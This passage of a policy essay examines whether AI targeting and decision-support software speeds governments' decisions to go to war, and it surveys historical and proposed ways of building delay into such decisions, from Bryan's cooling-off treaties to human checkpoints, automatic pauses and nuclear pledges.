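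India took longer each time, at 11, 12 and then 15 days, while AI was spreading through the world's armed forces. But each operation was also larger than the last, from raids on foot in 2016 to air strikes on nine sites in 2025, so the trend doesn't show that AI slowed India down. Governments have published little about how much AI their staffs used, and seven cases are too few to separate its effect from differences in geography, weapons and leaders. The table also leaves out every crisis in which leaders deliberated and then held back, so it can't show whether AI made such outcomes more or less common.

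### How fast targeting could still affect the decision

Maven's users reported saving time on work that mostly comes after a decision to fight, which is little evidence of how long leaders take to reach one. Trump's choice in February depended on his view of Iran, Netanyahu's persuasion and the movement of the fleet, none of which Maven speeds up. Yet leaders know what their forces can do before they decide, and that knowledge could influence them in several ways.

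Fast targeting might make leaders more confident of a quick victory. The reconstruction describes Trump as emboldened by the January raid in which American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. CSIS notes press reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a Palantir system, in that operation. If the software helped the raid succeed, it may have indirectly added to Trump's confidence about Iran, though nobody has shown how much it mattered to the raid. Trump already trusted his forces after they bombed Iran's nuclear sites the previous June, and he might have been as confident without any AI.

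Such confidence can be justified about the fighting but mistaken about the result, as Renic argued about Libya. In July 2026, Trump was considering a much wider offensive to make Iran open the Strait of Hormuz and accept his nuclear demands, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026). Caine had raised the problem of the strait in February. The president could not have learned from software that finds and ranks targets whether Iran would close the strait, or what he would do if it did.

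Better intelligence fusion could also give leaders more brief opportunities to attack. The report of Khamenei's meeting brought the attack forward because the target might disappear, not because of any threat to the United States. The reconstruction doesn't include how officials learned of the meeting, but software that tracks people and vehicles across many sources would find more such opportunities. A leader who was still undecided would then have to decide early or lose the chance. Most crisis-stability theory focuses on the fear of being attacked, but the prospect of losing a target also encourages leaders to act quickly.

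Planning software could influence a decision by leaving options out. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, calls this the triage trap. The software discards alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left. Under automation bias, by contrast, the commander can still see the alternatives. Talbert writes mainly about targets, but the same could happen with a list of responses to a crisis. A president offered three kinds of air campaign might decide quickly because nobody had listed a blockade or more months of talks. Staffs without AI also leave options out. Trump did hear about a negotiated alternative, because his two negotiators telephoned to describe it.

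Giving leaders the same screen as their commanders might change what the leaders discuss. One person familiar with Trump's conversations with Caine said that the president tended to confuse tactical advice with strategic counsel. When Caine warned of one difficulty and then mentioned that the United States had a nearly unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs, Trump seemed to think the second point cancelled out the first. A display of targets, aircraft and flight times would give such a leader more tactical detail but nothing about allies, oil prices or what happens after the bombing. It is unclear whether that would shorten the discussion. White House staff could check by recording how much of a meeting is spent on each subject with the screen on and off.

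Software that keeps plans continuously up to date would remove the kind of delay that helped hold back an air strike on Cuba in 1962. Scale AI calls these "living plans", which would take in new intelligence and adjust before a commander asked. In 2026 the time it took to move ships and aircraft gave Trump's advisers a similar delay, but they did not use it to change his mind. If the forces were already in place and the plan was always current, leaders would have no such delay unless they chose to wait.

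## Proposals to build delay into the decision

Decision friction is a step, rule or delay that officials add to slow a decision or give it more scrutiny. Governments were writing it into treaties before the First World War, and people have since proposed it as a remedy for AI.

### A year to cool off

In 1913 the US secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, began offering other governments a treaty that obliged both sides to wait before fighting. *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (UK Treaty Series, 1914) is the British version. The two governments agreed to refer any dispute that diplomacy could not settle to a commission of five people, and not to declare war or begin hostilities until it had reported. The commission had a year to report, and after that each government could act as it chose, including by going to war.

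Bryan explained in *Progress of the Peace Treaties* (1914) that this last freedom made the plan acceptable. Earlier arbitration treaties bound governments to accept a verdict, so they exempted disputes over vital interests, independence and honour, the ones most likely to cause wars. Bryan's commission could only report, so governments could let it examine any dispute. He expected the year to allow "time for the subsidence of passion" and for separating questions of fact from questions of honour.

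Bryan also saw that a government might use the year to arm. According to *The Twenty Peace Treaties*, an article in Bryan's newspaper The Commoner, the first five treaties barred both sides from increasing their military programmes during the inquiry, unless a third power threatened one of them. Most governments preferred to leave out this restriction, and Bryan agreed. Most of the treaties therefore allowed a government to spend the whole year preparing to attack.

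By 24 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, 34 governments had accepted the plan in principle, including Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. But this acceptance was not binding, and each treaty covered only disputes with the United States. Britain signed its treaty on 15 September, six weeks after entering the war.

The closest thing to a test came in May 1915, when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed 128 Americans. Germany had never signed one of Bryan's treaties, but he urged President Woodrow Wilson to propose an investigation anyway. Wilson sent a sterner demand, and Bryan resigned. The United States went to war almost two years later, in April 1917, so even without a treaty Wilson waited longer than Bryan's plan would have required.

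Only one Bryan commission is known to have met. According to the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992), the United States invoked its treaty with Chile in 1989 over a 1976 killing in Washington. The two governments asked the commission only to set the compensation. Neither was considering war, so the case is no evidence that governments would have observed the pause.

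### The League's three months

Under the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations, members agreed to take any dangerous dispute to arbitration or to the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the arbitrators' award or the Council's report. The Council had six months to report. A member that went to war sooner faced economic sanctions.

In the cases recorded in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, governments mostly ignored the rule. Japan began seizing Manchuria in September 1931, the League's Assembly found against it 17 months later, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Paraguay was already at war with Bolivia when it rejected a League settlement of 24 November 1934. It left the League on 23 February 1935, one day short of three months after the settlement.

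Ethiopia took its dispute with Italy to the League in January 1935. Italy spent the next months shipping troops to its neighbouring colonies. In late September the Council began work on a formal report, and *Historic Decision*, a newspaper account from that week, explained that Italy would incur penalties if it went to war within three months of the report's adoption. Italy invaded on 3 October. Four days later the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, while Italy's representative protested that the Council was deciding too fast. The sanctions that followed did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia.

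The delay therefore hurt Ethiopia, and Italy used the time. The League did better in October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border incident. The Council told both sides to stop, and Greece withdrew and paid compensation. Greece was a small country facing united great powers, whereas Italy and Japan were great powers themselves. But all these rules had an advantage over most current proposals for AI, because anyone could see whether a government had broken them.

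### Asking the legislature

A vote in parliament can delay a war without the rival's cooperation. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States and Britain prepared to strike Syria. The House of Commons voted against action by 285 to 272, and President Barack Obama then asked Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, though it kept some and used them again. The delay gave diplomats time to find an option that had not been under consideration.

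Legislators can also hurry. In August 1964 Congress authorised force in Vietnam three days after reports of a second North Vietnamese attack on American ships, an attack that almost certainly did not happen. Only two senators voted against the resolution. President Lyndon Johnson had ordered air strikes before he asked Congress to authorise force.

Leaders can often avoid a legislative vote before going to war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires American presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to get its approval to continue beyond 60 days. Both deadlines fall after the decision to use force, so neither lengthens the deliberation before it. German law requires parliament's consent before an armed deployment abroad, but lets the government ask afterwards if waiting would be dangerous. An AI system that warns of imminent attack would help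 a government claim that exception, even if the warning were wrong.

### When the law excuses haste

Lawyers trace that kind of exception to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. In December 1837 a British force crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and killed at least one American. The raid prompted Webster's test of "no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that Britain had met it. He said the raiders had expected to find the ship on the British side and discovered only on the way that it was moored across the river.

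Bryan assumed that governments always have time to investigate and should be made to use it. Under Webster's standard, they sometimes have no time and may lawfully act without investigating. American states combined the two ideas in a 1948 treaty on settling disputes, under which states need not delay self-defence against an armed attack to follow peaceful procedures. But the *Caroline* raid shows that this exception can be interpreted broadly, because the British had planned the operation and had no time to deliberate only after they had set out.

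AI could make this test harder or easier to meet. If software detected preparations for an invasion four weeks ahead, a government would struggle to claim that it had no time to think. If software put a high probability on an attack within hours, that would be the government's best evidence for the claim. Ashley Deeks, in the policy recommendations that Erskine collected for the Australian government, argues that a state which uses force because of an AI error probably breaks international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. She wants defence departments to state publicly what care they must take. If courts and allies came to expect a minimum check before a mistake counted as reasonable, the law would slow the decision somewhat.

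### Checkpoints and automatic pauses

Newer proposals put friction inside the staff process, inside the software, or into relations between rivals.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost of waiting | Could a rival exploit it? | Could a leader bypass it? | Could other governments verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkpoints | The government that adopts them | Yes, by staying below the trigger | Yes, by waiving the step | No, only insiders see the logs |
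| Automatic pauses | Mostly the defender | Yes, by taking ground before the pause | Yes, by overriding the software | Hardly |
| Giving a view before seeing the AI's | The user, for a few minutes | Hardly | Yes, by asking an aide | No |
| Second assessment or required dissent | Leaders and whoever is under threat | Yes, if it knows how long the review takes | Yes, by choosing tame dissenters | No, though an inquiry might later |
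| Limits on using AI warnings | A government that might miss a real attack | Yes, by hiding signs that only software would catch | Yes, once the warning is known | No |
| Training | Officials, before the crisis | No | Yes, by not attending | Partly |
| Survivable forces | Taxpayers | Hardly | No, the forces already exist | Partly, by observing them |
| Hotlines | Almost nobody | Yes, by stalling or lying | Yes, by not answering | Yes, by both ends |
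| Agreements on incidents | Crews, who give up some freedom | Yes, by testing the limits | Yes, but the rival would notice | Yes, from how craft behave |

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) observe that slow staff work used to force commanders to pause and reflect, and that AI removes those pauses. They propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined levels of escalation, and auditable records. A cabinet might adapt the idea by requiring a fresh decision before raising readiness, before moving forces to a border and before firing, so that each step would need its own justification instead of following from the last.

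Annett and Giordano also want the amount of human involvement to vary, with more for high-risk operations and possibly less for urgent ones. A decision to start a war in a crisis is both high-risk and urgent, and they do not settle which should take priority. Three 20-minute checkpoints would take about 1 per cent of a 96-hour crisis but twice the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so the proposal suits slow crises.

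A checkpoint also needs someone who is answerable for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises. They propose extending it, naming one accountable person for each engagement, and keeping readable records of how the software reached its output. They write mostly about targets. For a decision to go to war, the accountable person is already known, so the records would matter more. If the records included how long each official spent on an assessment, an inquiry could tell a real review from a 20-second one.

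The idea of an automatic pause comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell more than 9 per cent in minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another, and regulators then introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, suggests a military equivalent. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the kinds of weapons in use. If this measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued.

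They concede the main difficulty, that no one can halt armies the way an exchange can halt everybody's trading. They also admit that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. They would accept some tactical defeats for the defender to keep a skirmish from becoming a war, but a small country would find that hard to accept. If an invader takes a town in six hours and the pause begins in the seventh, the invader holds the town, whereas a trading halt does not favour whoever sold first in the same way.

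Their measure would also come too late for the decision to go to war, since it counts fighting that has already begun. A version for crises could track troop movements, surveillance flights and alerts. But governments often raise readiness to deter an attack, so the pause might stop a threatened state from protecting itself.

### Making users think first

Designers of consumer software have experimented with friction for years. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives examples such as waiting periods before a purchase and a prompt on X that asks people to read an article before sharing it. The paper proposes a way to classify these features but does not test them.

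In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI assistant, which was sometimes wrong, to help them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. A minister who dislikes reading briefings would probably benefit least from such designs and be the most likely to object to them.

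A second experiment is less encouraging. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding first took no longer over the task. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Making people commit to a judgement before they see the software's assessment can protect their independence without adding any time, but it may also make them stubborn. This is a real danger for a head of government, who may defend a view more firmly after stating it in front of the cabinet. It seems safer to ask analysts and advisers to write down private estimates before they open the assessment. The leader would then see how much each person's estimate changed after reading it, and an adviser who went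 from 10 to 60 per cent could explain why.

Nobody has tried these designs on people deciding whether to use force. Neil Renic, in Erskine's collection, suggests virtual-reality exercises that run the same decision at different speeds to find the point at which people can no longer question or override the system. Such exercises could also compare interfaces, and they would give planners an estimate of how many hours a cabinet needs, which neither experiment provides.

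### A second opinion

Since the Iraq inquiry, Britain's defence ministry has created formal ways to challenge its own plans. A 2018 handbook tells officials planning operations that anyone may challenge an assumption, and recommends red teams, groups assigned to criticise the plan. In 2022 the ministry set up an office for net assessment and challenge, which commissions outside studies and runs wargames. Yee-Kuang Heng, in his brief for Erskine, wants Australia to have similar units question AI output, and to make this a habit before any crisis.

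Software may do part of the questioning. A US intelligence research agency is developing a system that reads analysts' draft reports, points out weak reasoning and suggests evidence they missed. Such a check could be quick, but it would not be independent if it drew on the same data as the original assessment.

Dissent can also work against restraint. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outside experts, known as Team B, re-examine its estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The team's conclusions were more alarming than the agency's, and many proved exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that supported the case for war. A government that wants dissent to slow its decisions to use force has to ask its dissenters to argue against force, or at least for waiting, though leaders who choose their own dissenters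 can easily get round this.

Benjamin Zala would limit what AI-assisted warning data is used for, giving priority to tasks such as working out how forces could evade an attack. Under such a rule, a warning could justify dispersing aircraft but not bombing the enemy's. The advantage is that a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary dispersal rather than a war. The rule would be difficult to keep, though, because officials can't forget an alarming report when deciding whether to attack. A rival might also mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack.

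### Training before the crisis

Unlike most of these measures, training takes time before there is a decision to delay. Heng argues that governments spend heavily on improving models and too little on the people who use them. Erskine wants leaders to understand that AI systems make data-driven guesses and have no judgement. Her colleague Jenny Davis adds that subject experts, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists, should be central to the decision and have enough technical training to question what the systems show them. She does not think technicians alone could fill this role.

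A half-day course could backfire by making a minister trust AI more. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch to its answer, though the experiment did not test the effect of training. Trained analysts may also become complacent about their ability to spot errors.

Scored forecasting is a promising alternative. About 1,300 British civil servants took part in a government tournament with questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. Officials who forecast regularly learn how often they are right. They could make the same forecasts with and without AI to find out whether it helped. They would still learn little about rare events such as invasions.

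Renic also recommends more generally that governments keep some "slack" in how they decide on force. He compares over-efficient staffs to the supply chains that broke down in the Covid-19 pandemic because they held no reserves. In practice, slack could mean keeping enough analysts to produce an assessment by hand, and setting fixed hours for checking that managers can't cut as the software improves. Governments would have to pay these salaries every year, and finance ministries will see them only as waste until a crisis comes.

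### Lengthening the window

Other measures give leaders more time by making it less dangerous to wait. Submarines and other nuclear forces that can survive an attack are the clearest case, as Schelling argued. Conventional forces can also be protected. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force, much of it parked in the open. Air forces around the world then built concrete shelters, which made surprise raids less rewarding and flying first less urgent. Nobody can bypass a shelter in a crisis, and the rival can see it. However, a government confident of surviving retaliation may also feel freer to start a war.

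Communication links cost almost nothing, but they work only if both sides use them. The 1963 hotline was useful because Washington and Moscow each wanted to hear from the other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A rival can also use a call to stall while its forces move.

Agreements to prevent military incidents reduce the number of crises that need a decision. In 1972 the US and Soviet governments agreed that their warships would keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Officers from both sides met regularly to review complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could settle how an uncrewed vessel signals its intentions and how it must react to a warning shot, which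 Deeks's imagined submarine failed to recognise. Navies could check compliance by watching the vessels, without inspecting their software.

Deeks recommends that Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States run their AI systems against one another as well as together, to see how they interact. Zala recommends that nuclear powers hold regular talks to agree on dangers and red lines, and that they continue to make unilateral pledges.

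### What governments have promised

Governments' pledges so far concern human control of decisions rather than the time taken to make them. Erskine and Miller list several about nuclear weapons. The United States promises a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise at a 2022 conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024 but created no inspections or procedure for settling doubts.

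Congress included a related principle in the US defence act for 2025, which made it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out the president's decision. The act for 2026 set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework concerns how well the Pentagon tests its software, not how long people deliberate before using it.

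The summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, have produced the broadest wording. The 2024 Seoul blueprint calls for human control and involvement in actions that inform nuclear decisions as well as those that carry them out, so it covers AI that advises leaders. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

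Suppose a president receives an AI assessment that missiles are coming, reads a recommended response and approves it 30 seconds later. The president would have kept every one of these promises about human control of nuclear weapons, because a human was in the loop, made the decision and gave the order. None of the promises sets a minimum time, requires a second source or lets anyone refuse to proceed until a check is complete. Governments have promised even less about decisions to start a war that don't involve nuclear weapons.

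A pledge to allow more time for the decision would have to address the cause of the deadline. A nuclear power could stop planning to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, which would remove the reason for deciding in minutes. It could also require evidence from two independent kinds of sensor before anyone recommended a launch. Rivals could not easily verify either promise, but keeping one would still make the government less likely to act on a false alarm.

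### The case against delay

Osonde Osoba, who supports rules for responsible military AI, writes in Erskine's collection that an inefficient review under such rules could slow a state's decisions so much that its threats no longer deter. Suppose a rival could seize a border province in 36 hours, and the defender's forces need 20 hours to intervene. Leaders then have 16 hours to decide. If the law makes them spend 24 hours on review, their forces arrive after 44 hours, 8 hours too late. A rival who knows about the law can count on this delay instead of having to hope the leaders will be indecisive.

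A delay rule can reassure rivals only if they know about it, but then they also know how long they have. The League's Covenant was public, and Italy planned around it.

Delay can make a government more inclined to strike first. If a compulsory review slows its response to an attack, being attacked does it more harm. In Ellsberg's model, this greater harm means the government would prefer to strike first at a lower estimated chance of attack.

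Waiting also leads to deaths when leaders are right about the danger. Israel decided not to strike first on 6 October 1973, which preserved American support, but Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon and Israel lost heavily in the first days. In 1994 some 800,000 people died in Rwanda in about 100 days while other governments debated whether and how to intervene. Iraq overran Kuwait within two days in August 1990, and the coalition that drove it out took more than five months to act. The delay let the United States gather allies and win approval from the UN and Congress, but it left Kuwaitis under occupation for those months.

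The delay could apply only to a government that wants to use force first, but an exemption for self-defence would be hard to enforce because governments that start wars usually say they are defending themselves, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If the exemption covered attacks that are merely expected, almost any government could claim it, and an AI forecast would make the claim look more scientific. An exemption limited to attacks that have already begun would be much easier to enforce, because satellite images and reports from neighbouring countries can show whether troops have crossed a border. It would also require a government to wait until it was attacked, and few would promise that unless their forces, and enough of their people, could survive the first attack.
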